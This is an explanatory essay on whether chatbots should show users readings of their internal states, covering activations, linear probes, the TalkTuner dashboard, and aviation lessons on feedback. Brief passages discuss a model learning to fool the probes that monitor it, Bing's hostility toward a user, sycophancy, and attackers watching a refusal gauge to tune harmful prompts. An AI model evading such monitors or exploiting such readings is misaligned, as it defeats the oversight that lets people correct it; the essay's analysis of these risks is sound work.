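# Should AI systems show users their internal states, or only their outputs?

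## What users see and what the system holds inside

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots, programs that answer people's messages in text. Each uses a large language model, a neural network that its developer has trained on a vast amount of writing to predict how a text continues. Users see the answer, but the computation that produces it also carries information they don't see, such as an estimate of the user's age or a tendency towards flattery. Researchers have learned to read some of this information.

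Companies can be open about a chatbot in two ways. Output transparency means giving people information about what the system produced, such as a label that marks a text as AI-generated, a cited source, or an explanation attached to an answer. Internal-state disclosure means showing people a reading of the system's internal state, which is what the system holds while it works rather than what it writes. A reading is a value or a sentence that some method derives from that state.

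### From prompt to reply

When a user types "What should I wear to a formal dinner?", the chatbot's software puts other text in front of the question before passing it to the model. This text includes the system prompt, which is the company's standing instructions to the model, and perhaps notes saved from earlier chats or a document from a search. The software then splits the whole text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with a list of numbers.

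These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list for every token from the lists for that token and the tokens before it, so in later layers the list for "dinner" can reflect that the dinner is formal and that someone is asking about clothes. The list a layer computes for a token is called an activation. The computation depends on the model's weights, which are numbers that the developer set during training and that stay the same from one conversation to the next. The model computes new activations for each text, and these make up most of its internal state.

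The model uses the last layer's activation for the last token to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again to get the next. A 200-word reply takes a few hundred such rounds. Many current models write reasoning text, also called chain of thought, in which they work through the problem before answering. They produce this text in the same way as the answer. The model emits a special marker, and the software sends whatever follows to a separate stream, as the August 2026 essay *What is reasoning* explains.

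Llama 2 13B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, has 40 layers, and each activation is a list of 5,120 numbers. That comes to 204,800 numbers for one token and about two million for a ten-token question. Each round produces a single token from a vocabulary of 32,000. Nobody can make sense of the raw numbers, and many of them may not interest a user, but they could hold a great deal of information that the reply does not show.

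### A change of gender in Portuguese

Portuguese adjectives that describe a person usually take a masculine or a feminine ending. A chatbot telling a user she is ready must choose between *pronto* and *pronta*. *The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) describes a conversation in which ChatGPT addressed its user in the masculine, including when she asked for help choosing clothes for a formal event. When she mentioned that she was thinking of wearing a dress, ChatGPT switched to the feminine.

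In English, the same conversation would have used "you" throughout. If something inside the system changed when the dress came up, the form of address would not have shown it, though the advice might well have changed. Viégas and Wattenberg add that an English speaker can reveal a similar choice by giving ChatGPT a name and asking it to write about its owner in the third person, where it has to choose a pronoun. Few users would think to try this.

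Viégas and Wattenberg suggested that ChatGPT had a record of the user's gender and flipped it, but they offered this only as a guess. They pointed out that the statistics of the training data would lead anyone to expect feminine endings after the word "dress", even from a giant Markov chain, a program that picks each word by looking up what has tended to follow the words before it. Such a program has no representation of the person, yet its Portuguese could look just the same. They called the supposed representation of the user the user model. The system model is the system's representation of itself and its own behaviour, such as whether it is writing fiction or fact. In 2023 they had found no specific evidence of either in any large system, and in a footnote they left the checking to "the reader at OpenAI".

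Later work made the guess more plausible without confirming it for ChatGPT. Viégas and Wattenberg (2024), in *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, retold the story, still as an open question, then reported on a chatbot whose activations they could read. They had GPT-4 play users of different backgrounds and used this material to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. In the middle layers, the probe separated "upper" from "lower" socio-economic status with 97% accuracy, and they reported the same for gender, age and education. So at least one chatbot's activations have contained information about its user's gender. Someone would have needed ChatGPT's own activations to find out whether this was also true of ChatGPT in early 2023, and whether it changed the ending.

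### What companies could show, and what they show now

Companies could disclose five kinds of information, and they already disclose several of them in part. The table's last column comes from the companies' documentation from June to November 2026. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* cover stored memories. Anthropic's *Thinking* and Google's *Gemini thinking* cover reasoning text and are written for outside developers, who reach the models through an API, an interface for sending text to a model and getting text back.

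| What a company could disclose | What it reveals | Who can see it today |
|---|---|---|
| The output, with its labels and sources | The answer, and some of the material behind it | Every user; OpenAI may list sources below an answer that drew on personal context |
| The state of the surrounding software: instructions, stored memories, retrieved documents, tools in use | What the model had to work with | Users, in part: Anthropic lets them open, edit and delete what Claude has saved about them |
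| Reasoning text | The steps the model wrote on the way to its answer | Outside developers get a summary at most from Anthropic and Google, and can pass it on to users; anyone who runs an open-weight model, one with downloadable weights, gets the full text |
| Self-reports | What the model states about its own state or reasons | Anyone who asks it |
| Readings from activations | What a method can extract from the computation, such as a guess at the user's age | Whoever runs the model and can record its activations: the company, or anyone with the weights of an open model |

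Anthropic publishes the instructions, or system prompts, for its main Claude apps, including old versions, but not those for its coding tool, Claude Code. The programmer Simon Willison, who tracks the changes, compared the prompts of two successive models in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026) and found that the published text was incomplete. Claude described to him some rules for ending abusive conversations that are not in the newer prompt. When he asked where they came from, Claude attributed them to separate blocks of instructions that the software adds depending on which features are switched on. This self-report is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it against the text unless Anthropic publishes those blocks.

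Stored memories are easier to inspect. Anthropic says its settings page lists, by topic, everything Claude remembers about a user. ChatGPT's high-level memory summary, by contrast, can omit details and sources, and OpenAI warns that the list of sources under an answer "may not show every factor that shaped a response". Even when memory is off, OpenAI keeps a limited exception that lets it use personal context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), eligible users can review and change a memory summary. Gemini also labels answers that used saved information, but the label sometimes appears in error, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

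A memory page shows what a system has saved about a user, but it is easy to mistake for a view of what the model infers about them. In May 2025 Willison reported, drawing on an investigation by Johann Rehberger, that ChatGPT kept a detailed written summary of past conversations and inserted it into the context of every new chat. Such a summary is input to the model, like the user's own message. Anthropic says that by default Claude saves nothing about a user's health, religion or gender identity. This setting governs only storage, so the model's activations could still encode a guess at the user's gender during a conversation about a dress.

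Users can also follow some of what the system does. Claude's searches through past chats appear in the conversation as tool calls. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), GPT-6 Pro users have been able since October 2026 to open a completed task and see what each of several agents working in parallel did. The model in use is also part of the software's state. Users pick a model and a thinking level, but ChatGPT may continue with another model once they reach a limit, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

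The companies are more guarded with reasoning text, for reasons that a later section covers. No setting in Anthropic's API returns the raw text. Developers can request a summary, which a different model writes, and on the newest Claude models they get an empty field unless they do. The API also sends an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which developers cannot read but must pass back unchanged for the conversation to continue properly. Anthropic notes that Claude may also refuse to write out its internal reasoning in its answer. Google similarly offers summaries on request and sends encrypted "thought signatures".

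Anthropic's *Using extended thinking*, an older help article, describes an expandable section above the answer in the Claude app. The section contains a summary of the reasoning, which occasionally breaks off where Anthropic's safety systems have flagged the content. ChatGPT also shows summaries. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI advises people who run its open-weight model, and therefore get the raw text of its reasoning, to show their own users only a summary.

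So a user who opens such a panel is reading one model's summary of another model's text. The user also cannot tell from the panel how faithful that text is, meaning how well it matches the computation that produced the answer.

The help articles on memory and thinking in ChatGPT and Claude describe summaries, sources and tool calls, but no readings of the model's activations. These products let users inspect only material that went into the model, text that came out of it, and logs of what the software did.

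### Whether a state can be read, whether the reading is true, and whether to show it

People debating disclosure tend to conflate these questions and easily mistake a yes to one for a yes to all. For example, a probe that predicts users' gender with high accuracy shows only that the information can be read from the system's internal states.

It is harder to establish whether the reading is true, because it can be wrong in two ways. First, the probe may detect something other than the state it is named after. A gender probe might respond to the word "dress" wherever it appears, even when a father asks about a dress for his daughter. Viégas and Wattenberg raised the same doubt about their wealth probe, which predicted "wealthy" from the sentence "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" and might be capturing attributes of the user or merely of the user's words. Second, the probe may correctly report the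 system's internal state when that state is wrong about the user. ChatGPT addressed a woman as a man until she mentioned a dress. A display reading "male" before then would have been false about her but, if the conjecture of an internal gender feature is right, true about ChatGPT. She could have learned from that reading that her clothing advice might be meant for somebody else, whereas a faulty probe would only have misled her.

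Users may be better off not seeing some readings of a system's internal state, even accurate ones. Viégas and Wattenberg, whose essay proposes dashboards for chatbots, acknowledge that useful information can be undesirable to show. One of their examples is the user's gender, which is directly relevant to some requests but raises many problems when a system infers it automatically. Another is a coding assistant's estimate of the programmer's skill, which would reassure some people and insult others. They suggest deciding what to show with a test from an old saying about speech: "Is it true? Is it necessary? Is it kind?"

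What should be shown also depends on who is looking. The user is the person in the conversation. "Developer" can mean the company that trained the model, which can record any of its activations, or an outside firm that builds a product on the API and receives only text. Auditors examine a system on behalf of others, and regulators set rules and can demand evidence that a company has followed them. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) surveys the research and finds that people misunderstood each other because "transparency" meant something different to each group. Practitioners want to debug a model or reproduce a result, while users tend to want a basic overview that helps them judge whether to rely on it. People are dissatisfied when they get too little information, but too much can overload them and lower their trust. Mei and colleagues therefore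 ask that disclosure be honest, be understandable to its audience, and help explain behaviour that users have encountered themselves.

A file of raw probe outputs could meet an auditor's needs but almost none of a user's. The auditor can compare thousands of conversations and work out how often the probe is wrong, while the user has only one conversation and no error rate. But the user can check some readings more easily. If the probe shows that the system has put the user's age at 19, the user knows immediately whether that is right, while an auditor may have nothing to check it against.

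## The case for showing users a system's state, and the objections

Long before chatbots existed, designers had a rule that a machine should keep the people who depend on it informed of its state. Some of the best arguments for the rule come from aviation. In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power. This would have made the plane yaw to the right, but the autopilot corrected for it and kept correcting until it reached its limit. By then the crew had no time to find the cause. The plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control.

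In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman blamed such accidents on missing feedback, whereas others blamed automation itself. He asked readers to imagine that the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more, but the autopilot made the same corrections without alerting the crew. Norman also described a 1979 commuter plane crash that did not involve automation. The captain became incapacitated during the landing, perhaps from a heart attack, and the first officer did not notice because this captain hardly ever answered him anyway.

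Another of Norman's cases suggests that a visible state is not enough. An airliner was losing fuel from one wing, and the autopilot was turning the control wheel to keep the plane level. The wheel moves in front of the pilots, so anyone in the cockpit could have seen how much the autopilot was compensating, but nobody noticed until the second officer mentioned an odd fuel reading. When Norman took part in an informal re-enactment in a NASA simulator, the second officer missed the wheel again, although he had read the incident report.

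Alarms had not solved the problem. Each instrument had its own alarm, which went off at a single threshold, and the alarms were so numerous and unreliable that they caused trouble themselves. Norman wanted feedback more like the constant talk among a good crew, which keeps people informed without getting in their way, but he admitted that nobody knew how to build it. He also explained that designers often leave feedback out because the automation works without it. A chatbot can likewise answer questions without displaying its state. In a later essay on self-driving cars, Norman wrote that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete, because the people supervising it become complacent.

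Software designers have a principle called "visibility of system status". It is the first of ten principles that the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen wrote in 1994, refining a list he had made with Rolf Molich in 1990, as Nielsen (2023) recalls in *The 10 Usability Heuristics Reimagined*. The principle calls for prompt and suitable feedback that lets people know what the system is doing, according to Nielsen Norman Group's *Jakob's Ten Usability Heuristics*. The eighth principle limits this by calling for designers to leave out irrelevant information, since every extra piece on a screen competes with the relevant ones.

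### Robots that display their goals

A progress bar shows how far a machine has got. Some robot researchers have also shown people what the machine is trying to do. *Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) describes a small tracked robot that roams a pen looking for people. Its program ranks six "drives", or possible goals, by priority. They include Sleep, Detect Human and Emergency Avoid. An on-screen diagram highlighted the active drives.

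In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot, about half of them with the diagram. In the second, 55 adults watched the robot itself at a science centre in Bristol, where the researchers switched the screen on for some visitors and off for others. Nobody explained the diagram to the participants, who then wrote down what they thought the robot was doing and why. A researcher who did not know who had seen the diagram marked the answers out of 6. The diagram raised the average score from 1.86 to 3.39 for the video and from 1.89 to 3.52 at the science centre.

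This is good evidence that ordinary people can learn something from a machine's internal state. But the engineers had written the six drives, so they knew the label "Detect Human" was accurate. Nobody writes a chatbot's internal states this way, so researchers have to find them in the activations and then choose names for them.

*Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (2021) comes closer to showing a user model. It describes a robot that infers what its user wants and conveys its guess through augmented reality, which overlays images on the user's view, and through signals the user can feel. It also discusses showing the other goals the robot is still considering, and describes a possible system that would prompt the user when the robot is uncertain and suggest the input that would best resolve the uncertainty. A chatbot's display could use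 the same methods. For example, "probably an adult, possibly a teenager" would tell a user more than "adult" and would invite a correction.

### The argument for a chatbot dashboard

In their 2023 essay, Viégas and Wattenberg extended the rule to chatbots. They argued that text is not enough and that AI systems need dashboards, as other complicated machines do. Their argument has three premises: neural networks contain interpretable models of the world they deal with; the network's models of the user and of itself matter most to users; and a live display of these two models would help users.

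Viégas and Wattenberg supported their claim about neural networks by pointing out that researchers who look for interpretable representations often find them. In networks that process images, single units respond to curves, lamps or floppy ears. A network trained only on transcripts of the board game Othello developed an implicit representation of the board. Viégas and Wattenberg still called their premise controversial, and found it plausible that language models are just a haphazard collection of statistics. They added that even if only some features of the activations can be interpreted, displaying them could still be useful, provided they have a general effect on the system's behaviour.

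In this weaker form, the premise has held up well. *Dashboards for AI* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025), a revised version of the essay, adds that many of the representations researchers have found are causal, meaning that changing them changes the output in a predictable way. This doesn't establish that any particular chatbot has any particular feature, which someone has to check model by model.

In their second premise, Viégas and Wattenberg single out the system's model of its user (the user model) and its model of itself (the system model). A 53-year-old in London would want to know if a chatbot was giving her advice meant for a teenager in Cleveland, and the higher the stakes, the more this would matter. The user model might also contain attitudes. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user, "You have not been a good user", and called itself "a good Bing". Viégas and Wattenberg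 conjectured that it held some kind of judgement of the user and some model of itself. Knowing whether a chatbot was writing fiction or fact would also help a reader decide how far to believe it. They added that a system model in this sense does not imply consciousness.

Viégas and Wattenberg singled out the system's models of itself and of its user in 2025 because an interface always has a system and a user. The two models would therefore be relevant almost everywhere, but it doesn't follow that they matter most in any given case. A programmer may care more about which programming language or style the assistant is assuming. Viégas and Wattenberg accept that specialised tools may need to show other internal states.

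The last premise, that a live display would help, rests mainly on analogy. Cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers. The closest comparison is a Tesla's touchscreen, which shows the nearby cars, lanes and pedestrians that the software has inferred from its sensors, so the driver can judge how far to trust the software. Tesla's engineers designed the software's model of the road, whereas any models a chatbot has arise in training. Viégas and Wattenberg expect this difference to stop mattering once researchers can read the learned models reliably.

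The speedometer analogy is weak because a speedometer measures a quantity with an agreed unit, and anyone can check it against a measured mile and a stopwatch. No comparable unit or check exists for "the system takes you to be wealthy" or "the system is being sycophantic". Users also may not know what to do when they see that a chatbot is 60% in "fiction mode", whereas drivers know how to respond to a high speed. Viégas and Wattenberg cite Google's "Why This Ad" feature and the music service Pandora as precedents for showing people what a system has inferred about them, but both do so only on request and use categories that people designed.

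In 2023 they called the argument "tentative and untested" and said they had run no user studies. Their group has since built a prototype, TalkTuner, which later sections describe. But the 2025 version of the essay still says the question of which internal states will help users, and when, is "wide open."

### What the dashboard would look like

Viégas and Wattenberg proposed a panel of plain gauges, dials and lights beside the chat. They thought these might be enough, since much of the useful information would be a yes or no or a single number. In their mock-up, users choose which aspects of the two models to see. An orange highlight marks a rapid change, in this case a switch from factual to more fictional text.

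They suggest such alerts because a screen can't hold nearly all the readings, and a sudden shift in a normally unimportant one may be something the user should see. They would also make a feature that tracked a negative judgement of the user especially prominent, like a low-fuel light. Norman's cases suggest that this plan could miss gradual changes. The 747's engine lost power slowly, so an alarm for sudden changes might never have sounded. Norman wanted an autopilot that could report that it was compensating more than when the crew first engaged it. The same problem arises when a chatbot becomes a little more flattering with each message over two hours. Its display would need to compare the current reading with the one at the start of the conversation as well as the one from the previous message.

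They also proposed a data interface. A company that offers its model through an API could return readings along with the text, either in a separate stream or as markup inside the reply. Other firms could then display the readings however they liked, even as physical lights on a voice assistant. This would make displays much easier to build, but those firms would also receive the system's guesses at their customers' age, gender or wealth, which they could use for any purpose. The company offering the interface would need rules on which readings the firms may request and what they may store.

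Viégas and Wattenberg's test for a reading is whether it is true, necessary and kind. Necessity is the easiest of the three to judge. A user asking about medication may need to see the system's guess at their age, but a user asking for a recipe hardly needs to see its guess at their income. Kindness is harder to judge, because an unkind reading may explain what has gone wrong. If a coding assistant has classified a programmer as a beginner, that might be why its answers are so simplistic, and she can't correct the assumption unless she knows about it. It seems better to use kindness to decide how and when a reading appears, for instance only when the user asks, than to decide whether she can see it at all.

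The 2025 version discusses using dashboards to control AI systems as well as monitor them. Viégas and Wattenberg compare dashboards with the artificial horizon and the altimeter, which made aircraft much easier to control, and suggest that dashboards that let people steer the system may be especially important for keeping children and other vulnerable users safe. They also think dashboards could help with policy, as speedometers do with speed limits, and doubt that a society can agree on limits for AI systems while nobody outside the companies can see the quantities to be limited.

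### Reasons for disclosure

People want disclosure for several reasons, and each of them calls for a different kind of display.

One reason to show users a system's state is to help them catch errors and bias. Users can recognise a wrong guess about themselves and correct it in the next message. Bias is harder for them to catch. A gauge that shows the chatbot has classed the user as female could be accurate without showing whether the chatbot suggests lower salaries to women. To find that out, someone has to compare the answers that different people get, and the gauge can at most help them choose which comparison to make.

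Showing a system's state could also help people calibrate their trust, which means relying on the system as far as its abilities justify and no further. *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots* (Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson, 2017) gives the example of a robot that provides health care to elderly people. Patients who distrust the robot may refuse to use it and miss their treatment, while those who trust it too much may keep using it after it has malfunctioned. A good display should therefore sometimes lower trust. Theodorou and colleagues acknowledge that this can make a product less useful where its value depends on people trusting it, and a company that sells such a product has a motive to show only reassuring readings. A later section covers experiments on whether displays of internal states improve calibration.

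Under the argument from consent, if a system builds a profile of someone and acts on it, that person arguably has a claim to know, separate from any legal right, even if knowing doesn't improve their decisions or change anything else. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, accept that transparency can become valuable in itself, as a "right to know", though they are sceptical of many demands for it.

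However, a display notifies users of the system's guesses without getting their consent. By the time the gauge shows a guess at the user's gender, the model has already made it, and users ordinarily can't stop a model from computing such features when it reads their messages. To come closer to consent, the company would have to tell people beforehand what the system tends to infer, and let them correct a guess or stop the system from using it. By the same reasoning, people who would rather not see the system's guesses about them should be able to turn the display off.

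Finally, a reading could provide a check that does not depend on what the system reports about itself. Viégas and Wattenberg warn that there may be information about its internals that a system "cannot or will not express". Theodorou and colleagues see a related weakness in robots that alert users only when they detect their own unexpected behaviour. This may replace one black box with another, because a robot may not recognise that it is misbehaving. A probe that someone else has trained does not need the model to report anything.

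This independence is easily lost. Viégas and Wattenberg ask whether a system could learn to fool the method that extracts the reading, or trick the user into describing the system's state to it. The second can happen without any deception by the system, because a user who types "your dashboard says you're lying" puts the reading into the text the model processes next. They suggest a social norm against telling a robot its own emotions, but many users would surely break it soon, if only out of curiosity. A probe whose readings users never see doesn't have this problem, which is a reason to keep some safety readings for the company and its auditors.

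### Asking the chatbot, or testing it

The simplest alternative to a dashboard is to ask the chatbot a question such as "How old do you think I am?" Viégas and Wattenberg reply that people can talk to each other too, yet they still read each other's smiles and drumming fingers. The comparison is suggestive, but unlike a smile, which is part of ordinary communication, a probe is an instrument that an engineer has built and might have built badly.

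Norman's paper generally supports dashboards, but it also gives this objection some support. His model of good feedback was a colleague who speaks up. In his examples, nobody looked at the control wheel, which served as a rough gauge, but a single remark from the second officer about the fuel made the captain check the aircraft. A chatbot can make remarks, which the autopilots of 1989 could not, so a short sentence in the conversation, such as "I have been assuming that you are a student", might work better than a gauge in a side panel. But the second officer's remark was useful because he had just read an instrument. If the chatbot's sentence comes only from its ability to produce plausible text, it is a self-report and may be wrong. If the software triggers the sentence when a probe crosses some level, the sentence reports a measurement.

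Users also have to know what to ask. The Portuguese endings gave ChatGPT's user a clue that an English speaker would not have had. A display can show users an assumption they never thought to question.

Others argue that testing the system's behaviour is enough, and that if it gives good answers in thousands of varied tests, there is no need to know what its activations contain. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, describes the common view that such black-box testing provides some confidence, while a system that people can inspect allows further methods of verification. Norman's 747 shows why those methods may matter. While the autopilot could compensate, the plane's behaviour gave little sign of trouble, and the useful information was how much the autopilot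 was compensating.

Tests also give only overall rates. A system that is right about its users' ages 95% of the time is still wrong about some users, and the test report does not identify them. But testing is the better tool for finding bias, as the salary example suggests, and nobody should trust a gauge's reading until someone has tested it against the system's behaviour. The objection therefore succeeds against replacing tests with gauges, but has less force against using a gauge for what tests leave open, such as whether the system has a particular user's age right.

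### The charge of a double standard

Judges, doctors and recruiters make decisions that change people's lives, but they aren't expected to show their brain activity. Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. They cite a review of research on prejudicial publicity, which found that such publicity affects judges and jurors in similar ways, however hard they try to be impartial. People who explain a decision may be rationalising it afterwards, and may not know their real motives.

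Zerilli and colleagues' own proposal draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explaining a thing's behaviour by its physics, by its design, and by its beliefs and desires. Suppose Mary stays in on Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a home. A list of her brain states would be a hopeless explanation of why she stayed in. Zerilli and colleagues prefer explanations of automated decisions that resemble Mary's reasons to ones that aim at a tool's "architectural innards". Their example is a car insurer telling a customer that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if she had done 10% or less of her driving at night.

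Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues attribute people's sense that algorithms are harder to understand than humans to a mistaken belief that they understand how other people decide. Part of the public demand for transparent machines may rest on this mistake. If so, it weakens the argument that companies should disclose internal states simply because the public expects it, though not the argument that disclosure would help.

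Two replies defend a higher standard for machines. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, discuss the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. In Dennett's terms, the plane's stability system "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. An engineer also needs to know that the design relied heavily on one sensor, which had malfunctioned, and that explanation leaves this out. They argue that decisions should be as transparent as is feasible at reasonable cost. The default standard is higher for algorithms, they argue, because people can inspect and change an algorithm more easily than a brain and bear more responsibility for what they have designed. In a footnote they mention, without developing the point, that people have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive inspection, and machines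 do not.

The other reply is that hidden human processes are less worrying than hidden machine processes. Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that the concern should depend on how stable, uniform and safe the processes are. Human minds evolved slowly and resemble one another, so people know roughly what to expect from them. AI systems change fast and learn from very different data. They might discriminate in ways that no person would, and a plausible explanation could hide it. Hill does not measure how uniform people or AI systems are, but the point has some force for chatbots, because an update may change the behavior a user has learned to expect.

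Both replies support inspection by experts more strongly than they support a display on the user's screen. Investigators needed to know about the 737's sensor, but a passenger could not have used the information. For Hill's argument, it would be enough for auditors to study the hidden processes, even if the public never saw the readings.

The disagreement matters less for dashboards than for the tools Zerilli and colleagues had in mind, which make or support decisions on matters such as loans and parole. They feared that regulators would insist on simpler, less accurate systems in order to inspect them, but adding a dashboard to a chatbot doesn't require a simpler model. And although "the system takes you for a teenager" comes from the activations, it is much closer to one of Mary's reasons than to a list of her brain states. A well-chosen label could therefore pass their test, even though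 a display of 5,120 raw numbers would fail it.

But as Günther and Kasirzadeh explain, Dennett allows us to ascribe a belief to a system only if doing so helps to predict what the system will do. So if a gauge shows "teenager" but the chatbot answers exactly as it would answer an adult, the label is misleading, however well the probe scored on its training data. Zerilli and colleagues concede that a double standard would probably be justified if AI became significantly more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

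### Seeing without understanding

Critics of transparency, among them the scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, object that people can see into a system without understanding it. The robot experiments partly support this objection. People at the science centre who could see the diagram still scored only 3.52 out of 6, or 59%. Even some people with science or engineering degrees badly misunderstood the robot, including one who thought it was making a 3D map and might be about to throw something into a bucket.

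Their confidence rose as well. At the science centre, 50% of people without the diagram and 89% of those with it reported that they understood what the robot was trying to do, according to Wortham and colleagues. This question covered only the robot's objective, while the marks covered its behaviour more widely, so the figures are not directly comparable. They do suggest that designers should not rely on users' reports that a display is clear. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) distinguishes legible signals, which observers interpret correctly, from intuitive ones, which they find easy to understand without instruction. A gauge that is intuitive but not legible may be worse than a confusing one, because people at least know when they have not understood a confusing gauge.

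People understood the robot considerably better with the diagram than without it, so the objection is a reason to simplify displays rather than abandon them. Theodorou and colleagues cite a study in which people without a technical background could grasp basic ideas about machine learning but neither understood nor remembered information from technical inputs such as sensors. They recommend an overview for ordinary users, details for developers, and a way to switch between them. For a chatbot, that might mean a single line such as "assuming you are a beginner", which users can open to see the system's confidence in that assumption and what they can do about it.

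### Abuse, anthropomorphism and wrong readings

A display could also help people misuse the system. Someone trying to get a chatbot to produce harmful text could watch the readings to see which wording brings it closer to complying. Viégas and Wattenberg accept that this may happen. They compare it to the way a speedometer tempts some drivers to see how fast the car will go, but they think the benefits outweigh the harm.

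The speedometer comparison understates the risk, because a speedometer does nothing to make the car faster, whereas a live readout shows an attacker after every attempt whether to continue in the same direction. Some readings are riskier than others. The system's guess at the user's age is of little use in such an attack, but a gauge of how close the system is to refusing would be very useful. A company could show the first and either withhold the second or show it only in coarse steps. However, some of the readings an attacker would want are also safety warnings that would benefit honest users. Withholding a reading achieves little with open-weight models, since an attacker who has the weights can build a probe to obtain it.

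Gauges might also lead people to think of the system as a person. Viégas and Wattenberg advise against cartoon faces, which imply much more than a reading can justify, and they hope that dials and lights will remind users that they are dealing with a machine. Wortham and colleagues had a similar hope for their diagram, which contained no faces. In the video experiment, however, 65% of those who saw the diagram thought that the robot was "thinking", compared with 36% of those who did not. The two groups gave the robot similar ratings for intelligence. The researchers suspected that the number of steps the robot goes through just to get around a room surprised viewers.

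This result was barely significant, and at the science centre the gap shrank to 56% against 46%, which could easily be chance. So there is little evidence either that displays make people anthropomorphise machines or that a mechanical look prevents it. The words on the gauge probably matter more than its shape. "Deceptive" and "annoyed" suggest a mind whether they appear on a dial or under a cartoon, while "answers tend to agree with the user" describes sycophancy without suggesting a mind.

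The broadest objection is that the readings will sometimes be wrong. Viégas and Wattenberg reply by returning to the Tesla, whose screen sometimes shows cars flickering or jumping between lanes at a stop light. This can be jarring, but it reminds the driver that the system's model of the road is imperfect. They think a chatbot's display could do the same. If it showed that the system was unsure whether it was talking to an adult or a child, the user would know to clarify.

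This works in a Tesla because the driver can look through the windscreen and see where the other cars are. Users can likewise check facts about themselves, but they can't check the system model this way. If a gauge moves from "factual" to "fictional", the text may have changed character, or the probe may have reacted to a few literary words, and the user can't tell which. A steady gauge is no more reliable, since a probe can be consistently wrong. If false warnings are frequent, people will probably learn to ignore all warnings, including the true ones.

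The case for showing readings is strongest where users can check them against what they already know, and where a mistake requires only a short correction from them. For readings about the system itself, such as whether it is inventing things or flattering the user, the company would have to check them before showing them and tell users how often they are wrong.

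## Measuring a state with probes and trait directions

To turn the list of numbers in an activation into the single number on a gauge, researchers prepare a second list of the same length, multiply each number in the activation by its counterpart, and add up the products. This sum is called the dot product. Linear probes and trait directions both use it, and differ mainly in how researchers find the second list.

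### A probe for the user's age

TalkTuner, the dashboard built by Viégas and Wattenberg's group, uses linear probes. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain how they made the probes for LLaMa2Chat-13B, Meta's chat-tuned version of Llama 2 13B. They needed conversations with users whose age, gender, education and socio-economic status they knew, but such data was not readily available. So they used GPT-3.5 and the Llama model to generate 13,900 conversations, each from an instruction describing the imaginary user. They then used GPT-4 to check that the users matched their labels and that no other attribute was mixed in, as socio-economic status would be if too many of the men were shopping for luxury cars.

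To take a reading, the software adds an unfinished sentence after the user's last message: "I think the age of this user is". It records the activation for the last token of that sentence, where the model would have to predict an age. The probe turns this activation into a probability:

p = σ(⟨x, θ⟩)

Here x is the activation, θ is the probe's list of 5,120 weights, and ⟨x, θ⟩ is their dot product. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A dot product of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and −2 gives 12%. Training adjusts θ so that the probe gives high values for conversations with the right label and low values for the others. It also penalizes large weights. The chatbot's weights do not change during this training.

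Each subcategory has its own probe. The four age probes cover children, adolescents, adults and people over 64, and each separates its group from the other three. Gender has two probes, and education and socio-economic status have three each, which makes twelve per layer. The percentages within a category need not add up to 100, so the gender gauge can be low for both "male" and "female". Chen and colleagues planned a non-binary category but dropped it because non-binary identity was mixed up with sexual orientation in the generated conversations and the resulting probes.

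What a probe learns depends heavily on its training examples. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) object that the users in TalkTuner's training data reveal who they are mostly through stereotypes, because GPT-3.5 wrote them. A probe trained on such data may learn which topics GPT-3.5 associates with men. They used the same unfinished sentence as TalkTuner on three other open-weight models, but trained their probes on short introductions in which the user either states an attribute ("I am a 16-year-old") or doesn't. They also added a "no information" class, so a display built this way can show that the model has no information about the attribute, whereas a probe with only "male" and "female" classes may guess from weak evidence.

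Another problem is that the unfinished sentence prompts the model for the user's age, so the model may work out an answer that it would not have used in its reply. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that probing alone cannot show whether the reply depends on that answer, so researchers change the activation and see whether the reply changes too.

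### Correcting the model's picture of the user

Changing activations in this way is called steering. In the basic method, the software scales a direction to length 1, multiplies it by a chosen strength N and adds the result to the activation. If the direction is a probe's θ, the dot product of θ and the activation rises by N times the length of θ, so the probe's reading is certain to go up. But the model's reply may not change at all, because the direction that best reveals an attribute is not necessarily the one the model uses when it writes.

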